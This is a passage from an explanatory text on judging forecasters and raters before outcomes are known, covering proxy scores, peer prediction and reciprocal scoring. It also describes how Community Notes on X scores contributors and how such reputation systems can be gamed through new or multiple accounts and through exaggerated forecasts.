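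To find one-off insiders, Gómez-Cram and colleagues searched for accounts that opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event, and made at least $1,000, and found 1,950. The direction of these accounts' trades strongly predicted final outcomes, but this is partly circular, since an account had to make a profit to be on the list. Some of the 1,950 could also be newcomers who made one lucky bet. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the results of the largest winners, but there could still be many smaller cases.

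An insider's bet is valuable evidence about the event, wherever the information came from. But a new account has no record, so shrinkage would give its opinion little or no extra weight. If the same person later bet on an event without inside access, the earlier success would be no reason to trust the second bet. Separate records for each topic would help, but they can be very short. Nechepurenko gives the example of an account that has traded on fifteen events, only two of them geopolitical, which is far too few to judge its skill in geopolitics.

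## Scoring sources before outcomes are known

Every method so far needs at least some outcomes. But some questions won't resolve for decades, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and others never will. For example, nobody can observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 under a policy the government didn't adopt. A new source has no outcomes yet either, even if its questions resolve quickly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes threats to humanity's survival as a subject where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

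A *proxy score* replaces the missing outcome with something available now, usually other sources' answers.

### Distance from the crowd

The simplest proxy score is the squared gap between a source's forecast, p, and the crowd's current forecast, c:

Proxy score = (p − c)²

The proxy score is the Brier score with the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome, so lower is better. The expected Brier score instead averages the scores a source could get, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, gives the example of a doctoral student who sees a 15% chance of finishing his dissertation by the end of 2022, when a crowd of experts says 25%. His Brier score will be 0.7225 if he finishes and 0.0225 if he doesn't, so his expected score is 0.25 × 0.7225 + 0.75 × 0.0225 = 0.1975. For yes/no questions, the expected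 score equals the proxy score plus c(1 − c), where c is the crowd's probability. This extra term is the same for every source, so the two measures give the same ranking if all sources answer the same questions.

Suppose the crowd gives a storm a 70% chance of hitting Miami, while Fay says 75% and Gus says 30%. Their expected Brier scores depend on the true chance:

| True chance of a hit | Source | Proxy score | Expected Brier score |
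|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, as the crowd says | Fay (75%) | 0.003 | 0.213 |
| 70%, as the crowd says | Gus (30%) | 0.160 | 0.370 |
| 30%, as Gus says | Fay (75%) | 0.003 | 0.413 |
| 30%, as Gus says | Gus (30%) | 0.160 | 0.210 |

If the crowd is right, the proxy scores show exactly how much better Fay's forecast is. If Gus has seen a wind measurement that the others missed, he is the better forecaster, but his proxy score is just as bad. Over many such disagreements, Gus would be the better source if he were right more than 44% of the time, but his proxy score would still be worse than Fay's every time.

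Proxy scores can work even when the crowd is wrong about some questions, but its errors have to average out to zero and be unrelated to the errors of the source being scored. Over many questions, the crowd's errors then add the same amount to everyone's proxy score and leave the ranking unchanged. But if Fay reads the same news as most of the crowd, she makes the same mistakes, and her proxy score is better than she deserves. Including her own forecast in the crowd's has a similar effect, especially in a small crowd.

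A better reference forecast helps too. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) build theirs from recent forecasts, give more weight to people who update often, and push the result away from 50%. They also suggest using the consensus of a group with a better track record, such as superforecasters.

### Proxy scores in real time

Himmelstein and colleagues tested proxy scores on 406 online workers, who forecast outcomes such as the price of Bitcoin, the number of new COVID-19 cases and the winner of the 2020 US presidential election. The study ran in five rounds about three weeks apart, and 175 people took part in all of them. Everyone in a round answered the same questions at the same time, so nobody could look skilled just by answering later or choosing easier questions.

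People's average expected Brier scores correlated at 0.66 with their actual Brier scores. For single forecasts, the correlation was 0.56. Some of this correlation could come from a few questions on which the crowd happened to be right, so the researchers also split 11 questions into groups of five and six, in all 462 possible ways. Expected Brier scores on one group predicted accuracy on the other almost as well as actual Brier scores did.

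The researchers ranked people by their expected Brier scores so far and used the top ones to forecast the next round. The top person alone was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. The same person came first in every round, which could have been luck, but drawing people at random from the top 50 also worked. But larger groups of top scorers were not clearly better than larger random groups. Proxy scores mostly helped by excluding people who make large errors, which a large crowd cancels out anyway.

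This makes proxy scores more useful for deciding whom to leave out than for ranking the rest. They also save money, since a few well-chosen forecasters cost less than a large crowd. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) conclude in *The Wisdom of Many in Few* that the method can identify talented forecasters before any event resolves.

### Peer-prediction scores as weights

Economists and computer scientists have developed more elaborate scores under the name *peer prediction*. Their original purpose was to pay people for honest answers that nobody could check. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used them to decide whose forecasts to combine:

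1. Score every forecaster using only the forecasts, and rank them.
2. For each question, keep the highest-ranked people who answered it. The number kept is 10% of all forecasters, or ten if that is more.
3. Average their forecasts equally, either as probabilities or as log-odds.

They tried five scores. One was a proxy score like the one above, though its reference forecast came from a statistical model. Another, the surrogate score, draws a stand-in answer from the crowd. If the other forecasters average 70%, the stand-in is "yes" with a probability of 70%. The method then corrects for the chance, e, that the stand-in is wrong. In the simplest case, where both kinds of mistake are equally likely, the corrected score is

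((1 − e) × Brier score if the stand-in is right − e × Brier score if it is wrong) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose the stand-in's error rate, e, is 20% and a source gives an event a 90% chance. The source scores −0.26 if the stand-in is "yes" and 1.08 if it is "no". Both values are outside the range of a real Brier score, but if the event happens, the stand-in is "yes" 80% of the time, so the score averages 0.01, the source's true Brier score. Finding e without outcomes is hard, so the method infers it from patterns in the forecasts across all the questions.

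The other three scores reward agreement between pairs of forecasters. The simplest, correlated agreement, subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance. If two people each say "yes" half the time and agree on 80% of questions, they score 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Two people who say "no" to everything always agree, but they score zero because their expected agreement by chance is also 100%.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, all five scores rank people by some measure of accuracy, but only under strong assumptions. For most of the scores, the questions must be independent and similar to one another, and any agreement among forecasters must come only from their responses to the truth. Scores based on correlation also need forecasters who do better than guessing, because someone who is always wrong is as predictable as someone who is always right.

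The researchers tested the method on 14 datasets, each with 20 to 3,086 forecasters and 50 to 122 yes/no questions. Four datasets came from the first IARPA tournament, three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and seven from surveys at MIT. On Brier's original scale, where always answering 50% scores 0.5, the plain average of all forecasters scored 0.290. The plain average of the selected forecasters scored 0.221 to 0.230, depending on the score used to select them. The selected forecasters' average was significantly better on eight to ten datasets and significantly worse on at most one.

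The three groups of datasets gave very different results, however. These are averages of the published scores:

| Datasets | Everyone, plain average | Everyone, log-odds | Selected, plain average | Selected, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First IARPA tournament (4) | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.082–0.088 | 0.066–0.069 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3) | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.158–0.175 | 0.146–0.169 |
| MIT surveys (7) | 0.410 | 0.526 | 0.321–0.344 | 0.375–0.422 |

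The log-odds columns double the average log-odds, which pushes the result away from 50%. In both tournaments, doing this with everyone included worked at least as well as selecting people and taking a plain average, so much of the gain over the plain average of everyone didn't require knowing who was skilled. In the MIT surveys, where the majority was right on only 58% to 76% of questions, doubling the log-odds made the crowd more confident in its mistakes, and selection helped much more. Peer-prediction scores are therefore useful mainly when someone doesn't know which kind of crowd they have, because the scores work reasonably well for both.

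These scores can still fail to identify better forecasters. On one MIT dataset, the plain average of the forecasters they selected scored between 0.522 and 0.536, worse than both the plain average of all forecasters (0.473) and answering 50% every time. Wang and colleagues also found little benefit in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, probably because each person had made fewer than 40 forecasts. They warn against using the scores when forecasters discuss the questions first, or when the forecasters are programs trained on similar data with similar methods. For example, the three AI models whose errors had a correlation of 0.96 would have received excellent scores for agreeing with each other.

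### Forecasting other people's forecasts

An organiser can ask people to predict what others will say, instead of comparing answers afterwards. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. If a forecaster expects the other team to be well informed and unbiased, her best guess of its median is also her best guess of the truth.

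This could go wrong if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, and nobody would gain by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do the research regardless, they have to do it too to match her answer. This argument assumes careful research leads everyone to the same answer.

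Karger and colleagues discuss four other ways the method could fail:

- A forecaster may expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias. The proposed remedy is to recruit people with strong track records.
- She may ignore information that she thinks the other team lacks. The remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.
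- She may not try very hard. Teams can require visible contributions and have outsiders judge the reasoning.
- She may collude with a friend on the other team. Organisers can keep membership anonymous or use more than two teams.

The second remedy works only for information that isn't very hard to find. If each person had only a 1% chance of finding the article, the whole team would miss it 61% of the time, and a forecaster who had read it would, like the lone dissenter, do better to ignore it.

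In a randomised test in June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The researchers measured each person's error relative to the control group's average, so lower is better:

| Group | People | Median error |
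|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 |
| Matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate as those who tried to match reality. On a second measure, which scored people's ranges as well as their middle estimates, the first group did slightly worse. That measure isn't a proper score, since it rewards people for making their ranges too narrow, so the difference is hard to interpret.

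The test shows that the method gets people to make an effort on questions less than four weeks ahead, where a good answer was fairly easy to look up. It doesn't show that the method would do the same for questions about the next century, or that people who are good at matching others deserve more weight. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of a dozen forecasters estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams made similar recommendations, but the score rewards agreement, so this is weak evidence that they were right.

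Another method asks people for both their own answer and a prediction of everyone's answers, then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. According to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, the aim is to find correct answers when people who don't know the subject outnumber the experts. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say "yes" and 40 say "no". The "yes" group expects 85% of people to say "yes". The "no" group expects 60%, because its members know that the question is misleading. The average prediction is 75%, so "yes" is less popular than expected and the method chooses "no". According to MIT, the method works when the crowd as a whole has enough information to determine the answer.

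A version for probabilities, minimal pivoting, doubles the average forecast and subtracts the average prediction of other people's forecasts. If the two averages are 60% and 75%, the result is 45%. The evidence for such methods is mixed. On the seven MIT datasets, Wang and colleagues found that minimal pivoting scored 0.423, slightly worse than the plain average (0.410) and much worse than selecting people by peer-prediction scores. But *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) presents a different algorithm that also uses predictions of other people's forecasts, and this algorithm significantly outperformed existing methods on 500 yes/no problems.

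### Behaviour and tests

How people forecast is also evidence of their skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 measures and put them in five groups, roughly from strongest to weakest: past accuracy, agreement with others, behaviour on the platform, psychological tests, and expertise. Many of the behavioural measures record activity, such as the number of forecasts or site visits. Others record whether a person gives probabilities that are consistent with each other or skips questions with no correct answer.

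How people change their minds is one of the more informative signs of their accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein separate how often someone updates, how large the changes are, and how often the person re-enters the same forecast. Himmelstein and colleagues list revising beliefs in small steps among the predictors of accuracy. Someone who moves from 40% to 44% and then to 47% is probably following the news from a sensible starting point, while someone who moves from 40% to 90% and back to 35% is probably overreacting.

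Probability theory gives a standard for how much a forecast should move. If a forecaster uses information correctly, the squared changes in their probability p should on average add up to the fall in p(1 − p), which measures the remaining uncertainty. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and then to 80% again has squared changes of 3 × 0.09 = 0.27, while the uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. One such case could be bad luck, but a large excess of movement over many questions indicates overreaction. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite work by Augenblick and Rabin, who found that most forecasters in the first IARPA tournament consistently moved too much.

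These signs work best as a starting point for weighting sources whose forecasts can't be checked yet, because they measure habits that often accompany accuracy rather than accuracy itself. They are also easy to fake. For example, a forecaster who knows that small updates increase the weight given to their opinions can change a forecast by one point every day.

A test is a quicker way to score a completely new source. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* takes an hour and explained 75% of the differences in people's accuracy. Sensitivity to base rates and the ability to correctly update probabilities both predicted accuracy, even after allowing for general intelligence. The top 20% of test-takers were about as accurate as superforecasters. The SAGE team's tests and demographics together explained only 14%, but the new test includes real forecasting questions, so it is partly a short track record.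 According to a newsletter article of the same name, the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, much like proxy scores.

### Short-term questions as stand-ins

Another option is to judge people's long-term forecasts by how well they do on short-term questions about the same subjects. The best evidence on this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament brought superforecasters together with experts on nuclear, biological, AI and other risks. Both groups forecast catastrophes and many nearer events.

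By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's forecasts of long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Weighting people by their short-term accuracy instead of equally would therefore barely change the average forecast of each risk.

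Short-term accuracy doesn't settle the disagreement about long-term forecasts. It could still be useful for judging them, but nobody can test that until we know which long-term forecasts are right. The record so far is also a weak test of skill. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall. Individual forecasters from both groups failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

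The results for separate topics show why the overall record is hard to apply. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |
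| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The AI questions are more relevant to weighting forecasts of AI risk than the question about the price of hydrogen. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. But all four results reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one test than to four. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030.

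### Combining calibrated forecasts without outcomes

Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, consider someone who never sees outcomes but knows that every source is calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 30% of the days when a source gives a 30% chance of rain. They show that such forecasts can contain more information together than any one of them does alone.

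In their example, two experts forecast rain over a period divided into three equal parts:

| Part of the period | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Plain average | True chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middle | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from calibration alone. Expert 2 says 2/3 only in the first part, so it must rain on two thirds of those days. Expert 1 says 1/3 in both the first and middle parts, so it must rain on a third of the days in those two parts together, which is possible only if it never rains in the middle part. Each expert alone would have a Brier score of 0.222, their plain average 0.204, and the deduced forecast 0.148. No fixed weights between zero and one could produce the deduced forecast, because in the middle part it is lower than both experts' forecasts.

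Calibration usually leaves more than one set of true chances that fits the forecasts. Guo and colleagues consider every such set and choose the decision rule with the best worst-case result. They prove that a forecaster can learn this rule over time just by watching how often each combination of forecasts occurs. The proof assumes that the combinations come from a fixed distribution, and without that assumption no method can guarantee success.

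The main obstacle to scoring sources before outcomes are known is that we need to know the sources are calibrated, and checking that normally requires outcomes. The method would suit a weather service whose models have long records elsewhere and now cover a region with no rain gauges. It is much harder to justify for forecasts about the next century, because calibration on short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones.

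### Errors that everyone shares

No proxy can detect an error that the whole group makes. Suppose the superforecasters' 2.3% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level had served as the reference in the 2022 tournament. Someone who said 50% would have had a proxy score of 0.23, against almost zero for someone who said 2%. After AI reached that level, their Brier scores would have been 0.25 and 0.96, respectively.

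The more elaborate methods would not have helped. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded a forecast of 2.3% because the superforecasters believed that figure. Peer-prediction scores treat agreement as a sign of knowledge, so people who share an error look skilled. Asking people to predict others' answers can overcome a mistaken majority, but only if a minority knows the right answer and realises that most people don't. If every source is overconfident in the same way, a method that assumes calibration starts from a false premise.

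All these methods use only what the sources say, and the sources would have said the same things whether or not they were right. A platform that treats its members' consensus as the outcome has the same weakness. A reference group with different training can help only if it doesn't make the same mistake. In this case, scoring against the experts' 8.6% would still have given the person who said 50% a proxy score of 0.17.

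## Running a reputation system whose members respond to it

Unlike weather models, people who know that their scores will affect their influence can change what they say, which questions they answer and which account they use. Their records may then reflect how well they exploit the scoring system as well as how much they know.

Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) is the best-documented case. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. X publishes the ratings and the code, so researchers can rerun the whole system with changes.

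### How Community Notes keeps score

A rater marks a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core of the algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint) + error

The program estimates these quantities from the ratings alone, without any information about anyone's politics. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a note with an estimated quality of at least 0.40 gets the status "Helpful" and goes public. A note below −0.05 becomes "Not Helpful", and the rest generally stay at "Needs More Ratings".

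Suppose the overall average is 0.4, and raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. All 90 raters from the first camp mark a note as helpful, and all ten from the second mark it as not helpful. The note has 90% support, but the best fit is a viewpoint of 0.5 and a quality of only 0.1. Another note gets 85% support in both camps, for a viewpoint of zero and a quality of 0.45. Only the second goes public. (The real program also pulls its estimates towards zero, which this example ignores.)

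Contributors have one track record for rating notes and another for writing them. The rating record, called Rating Impact, determines who may write notes. According to Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes*, newcomers start at zero and can write once they reach five. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches the status the note eventually gets and falls when it doesn't. Writers lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their last five notes got the status Not Helpful. This rule applied only to newcomers at first, but Twitter extended it to everyone because it had greatly improved the average note, according to the announcement quoted in BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive*.

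The second record determines whose ratings count in full. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* defines it as

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t

Here t is the number of valid ratings a person has made, s is the number of those that matched the note's final status, and h is the number of notes the person marked as helpful but other raters strongly agreed were harassment or abuse. Someone with 27 matches in 30 valid ratings scores 0.90, but marking one such abusive note as helpful lowers the score to 0.57.

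A rating counts toward the rater's record only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first received a status. (If a note later switches between Helpful and Not Helpful, ratings made before the latest switch count.) Without this rule, anyone could build a perfect record by rating old notes whose status was already visible. The limit is 48 hours because X releases the rating data then. Late ratings still affect the note itself.

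The algorithm estimates the quality of every note, scores the raters, removes those who score below 0.66, and estimates again. It also removes people with fewer than ten ratings and people whose own notes have done badly. X changes these rules often, so the figures may change.

The threshold does little to screen out people with short records. A rater needs ten ratings in total, but only one has to be valid. Someone who rates by coin toss has a 50% chance of passing with one valid rating, 17% with ten, and about 0.1% with 100. A stricter filter would also throw away data. Community Notes' *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) explains that separate models for individual topics skip the filter because it leaves them too few ratings to make confident predictions.

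### Raters who guess the verdict

The "outcome" in both records is the raters' own verdict, so critics object that the system rewards people for guessing the consensus. Suppose a rater thinks a note is good but expects a 70% chance that its status, if it gets one, will be Not Helpful. If a match earns one point and a miss loses one, an honest rating has an expected value of −0.4 points, compared with +0.4 for rating against her own opinion and zero for skipping the note.

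The defence is that raters have to guess whether a note will win support from both sides, so knowing what their own side likes isn't enough. Good sources and accurate wording are among the few things that both sides may accept. The time limit stops raters from simply copying a note's published status.

This only partly solves the problem. A specialist who knows that a plausible note is wrong still loses points for saying so, even though her rating may be the most valuable one. As a partial safeguard, X holds a note to a higher standard if "Incorrect" ratings are surprisingly popular among people who the model predicted would not give them.

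Requiring agreement also limits moderation of divisive subjects. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (*Science Advances*, 2026), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They found that the algorithm selects notes with support from both sides, and that polarising posts get too few notes as a direct result. In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2026), Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues cite a report that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election were never shown to the public.

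Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for conformity by comparing ratings before and after October 2022, just after Rating Impact began. The share of raters in the smaller viewpoint group fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and its remaining members moved towards the centre on average. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between ratings and how well a note matched the rater's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics received relatively few notes after the change.

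Most of these changes have another explanation. If raters had become less partisan and started judging notes on their merits, their estimated viewpoints would also have moved towards the centre, which is what X wanted. Twitter also changed owners that October, and there was no comparison group without Rating Impact. The lack of notes on controversial topics is better evidence for the critics, because avoiding those topics is the safest response to a penalty for disagreement.

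### Verdicts that change

A track record based on verdicts is only as reliable as the verdicts. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 437,396 notes with 35 million ratings up to July 2024. Only 43,782 were ever displayed, and 30.2% of those later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. Notes about politics and health and notes on posts by influential users were more likely to disappear.

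Chuai and colleagues counted a note's ratings in 15-minute intervals for the four hours before and after it went public. The number of ratings immediately rose by 39% on average, by 90% for notes that later disappeared and by 17% for those that lasted. Raters who had usually agreed with the note's writer became more favourable, and those who had usually disagreed became less favourable. The raters who had usually disagreed supplied only 7.9% of the ratings. When the researchers reran the algorithm without those ratings, estimated quality rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

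Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does. The rerun is weaker support than it seems, since removing a note's harshest critics is likely to raise its score whether or not they are right. Luck probably also contributes, because a note goes public when its estimate first crosses the threshold. Some notes cross it after a run of favourable early ratings and would fall back anyway. X limits the problem by locking a note's status after two weeks, as Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*.

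A small number of people also have a large effect on the verdicts. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, used all 184 million ratings up to December 2025, from about 1.3 million raters. About 20% of the raters made 80% of the ratings, and the most active tenth were also the most politically polarised. The researchers removed the most active raters, unlocked all the notes and ran X's algorithm again.

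Removing the ten most active raters caused 4,587 of the 152,565 public notes (3%) to lose their status, and another 7,768 notes to lose their Not Helpful status. Removing 10,000 raters reduced the overlap between the old and new sets of Not Helpful notes to 69%, measured as the notes in both sets divided by the notes in either. The paper describes these 10,000 people as 0.007% of raters, but they are about 0.8% of the 1.3 million raters.

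These simulations show that the most active raters affect the results, but not that they distort them. Removing these raters also removes a great many ratings, and some notes would lose their status after any loss of data. A fairer test would compare the effect with that of removing the same number of ratings at random. Still, a filter based on accuracy doesn't limit how many notes a person rates, so someone who passes it and rates 10,000 notes influences far more verdicts than someone who passes it and rates ten.

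### Two proposals for weighting raters

After adjusting for viewpoint, the model gives equal weight to all raters who pass the filter. Two groups of researchers have proposed giving better raters more weight, but they disagree about what makes a rater better.

Alimohammadi and colleagues would use the model to predict each rating, then measure how much a person's ratings vary around the predictions. Raters with less variation would get more weight, under the same inverse-variance formula that forecasters use for numerical estimates. A person who consistently disagrees with the majority could keep full influence if the disagreement is predictable. This weighting improved predictions of ratings the researchers had held back.

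*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) objects that predictable raters aren't necessarily informative. Suppose the quality of notes typically varies by 0.2. Someone who marks everything as helpful will typically miss the model's prediction by 0.2. A careful rater who responds to quality, but inconsistently, might miss by 0.4. Inverse-variance weighting would then give the person who marks everything as helpful four times the weight of the careful rater.

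Goyal and colleagues' model multiplies a note's quality by a number for each rater, which measures how strongly that person's ratings respond to quality. The number is close to zero for someone who marks everything as helpful, so that person has almost no influence. They tested the model on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy. It also reduced the effect of simulated coordinated attacks.

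The objection to inverse-variance weighting is convincing, but Goyal and colleagues' model doesn't check ratings against an outside outcome either. It defines accuracy as closeness to the estimate that emerges after many ratings. If both camps shared a mistake, it would still count as quality, and the raters who made it most consistently would gain influence.

### Safe choices and copied ones

Rater helpfulness isn't adjusted for difficulty, a fault it shares with a raw average of Brier scores. A person who rates only obviously good or bad notes might match 95% of verdicts, while one who rates disputed notes and matches 62% falls below the threshold, even if nobody else does better on those notes.

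Comparing each rater with others on the same items would correct this. However, every item would then need enough raters, and people who are scored against the crowd have a reason to disagree with it. Assigning items at random is another remedy, but it sends people to subjects they know nothing about, and volunteers may leave.

Copying a respected source is safe in the same way. A platform can discourage copying by hiding opinions until everyone has committed, as Metaculus does with its median forecast, or by crediting only early ones, as Community Notes does. Hiding opinions keeps useful information from readers who need it now. Crediting only early opinions gives people no reason to return when new evidence appears.

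Hiding names can help too, because contributors then can't follow a famous colleague. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research finding that when X stopped linking contributors' notes to their public profiles, contributors posted more often and their posts became more neutral and better in quality. But hiding names also prevents readers from checking a contributor's expertise or conflicts of interest for themselves.

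### New, multiple and borrowed accounts

A person with a bad record can abandon their account and open another. Shrinkage makes this attractive, because it sets a newcomer's estimated accuracy to the group's average. Suppose the average is 60%, and the prior is worth 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones. An account with 25 right answers out of 50 has an estimated accuracy of 53% and a log-odds weight of 0.11. A new account would have a weight of 0.41.

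People with bad records can gain by opening new accounts unless newcomers start with no more weight than the worst existing account. Friedman and Resnick argued in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that if new names are free, a community has to distrust newcomers, including the honest ones. Community Notes starts people at zero and makes them rate notes before they can write any. As a result, an expert who joins today has little say, even though the best estimate of her skill is at least average. Negative weights bring back the incentive to start again, since anyone who has one can return to zero with a new account.

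One person can also run many accounts. With 16 accounts, a person can submit every possible set of answers to four yes/no questions, so one account is certain to get all four right. The owner then keeps that account, with its perfect record, and discards the rest. Ten questions would take 1,024 accounts. Correcting for multiple comparisons helps only if the correction counts the discarded accounts.

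One person with several accounts can also vote several times, just as one news report can be counted several times when several sources repeat it. Community Notes requires a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. These requirements make multiple voting slower and more expensive but don't prevent it, and they exclude some honest people. A system could also merge accounts that behave alike, but this penalises people who independently reach the same conclusions.

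When opinions are weighted by money, traders can't gain influence by opening more accounts. A trader who splits $100 between five accounts has the same total influence on the price as before. But a trader with more money doesn't necessarily have a good record.

A source with a good record can also sell its account. Suppose one with 80 right answers out of 100 sells to someone who guesses. With a prior worth ten right answers and ten wrong ones, the account's weight is 1.10 at the time of the sale. After the buyer has answered 20 questions and got half of them right, the weight is still 0.92. If outcomes take years to arrive, the buyer keeps the full weight until then.

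A platform can periodically recheck identities, which somewhat reduces privacy. It can also count recent outcomes more heavily, which makes all the weights noisier, or limit how much any account can affect one decision, which also limits the influence of the best sources. None of these measures would detect an owner who keeps the account but sells a single endorsement.

### Early winners who stay on top

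If members' weights affect the outcomes used to set their later weights, an early lead can last without skill. Suppose five people vote on every item, and the weighted majority decides what counts as right. One of them did well early and has three votes, while the others have one each. Even if all five now vote by tossing coins, the person with three votes will be counted right unless the other four all vote the other way.

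The leader needs only one of the other four to agree, so she is on the winning side 15 times out of 16, or 94% of the time. Each of the others is on the winning side 56% of the time. If the platform then sets log-odds weights from these records, the leader gets 2.71 and the others 0.25 each. She can now outvote all four together, so from then on she is always on the winning side and always scored as right.

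One remedy is to score each person against a verdict calculated without their own vote. In this example, everyone's accuracy then falls to 50%, apart from ties. The platform has to calculate a separate verdict for every rater, and the method fails if the others copy the leader, because their votes still include her opinion. Scoring people against an outside outcome is better, where one exists.

Another remedy is to cap weights. The Community Notes filter does this in effect, since everyone who passes it counts equally. But a cap also keeps a source that really is right 90% of the time from getting the influence it deserves. Letting old successes fade, as Fixed Share does, gives newcomers a chance to catch up, but it doesn't help if the leader's current votes still decide the outcome.

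The same thing can happen to groups. Removing raters who disagree with the first-round verdict moves the second-round verdict closer to it, and the second-round verdict then determines who passes the filter. Requiring support from both camps limits this, but only while enough people from the smaller camp remain.

### Exaggerating to win a prize

Under a proper score, people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but someone who wants to finish first has a different goal. Suppose three people forecast a single event, and the one with the lowest Brier score wins a prize. Two say 60% and 80%. The third correctly believes the chance is 70% and has a good idea of what the others will say.

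| Third person's forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0% |
| 81% | 0.036 | 0.656 | 0.222 | 70% |
| 59% | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.222 | 30% |

If only the best score on a question wins, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can't win by saying so when two others have said 60% and 80%. Saying 70% gives the best expected score, but the 80% forecast will be closer if the event happens and the 60% forecast will be closer if it doesn't. Saying 81% makes the expected score slightly worse but wins if the event happens, which the forecaster thinks is 70% likely. The others have the same incentive to exaggerate, so the forecasts may spread towards 0% and 100%. Scoring more questions helps accurate forecasters, but in a large field the winner will often still be someone who gambled.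 Weights based on rank, or given only to the top few, create the same incentive.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018), which is to award the prize by a lottery. For one event and n people, each person's chance of winning is

1/n + (own score − average score of the others) / n

where a score is one minus the Brier score. In the example, the honest forecast now has a 33.7% chance of winning and the forecast of 81% has a 33.3% chance, so exaggeration no longer pays. With several independent events, the organiser holds a lottery for each, and whoever wins the most lotteries gets the prize.

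The drawback is that skill hardly matters on any one event. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of events this method needs to find a nearly best forecaster grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. Standard online learning methods need far fewer events, but they make honesty only approximately the best strategy.

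### Weights that reward honesty

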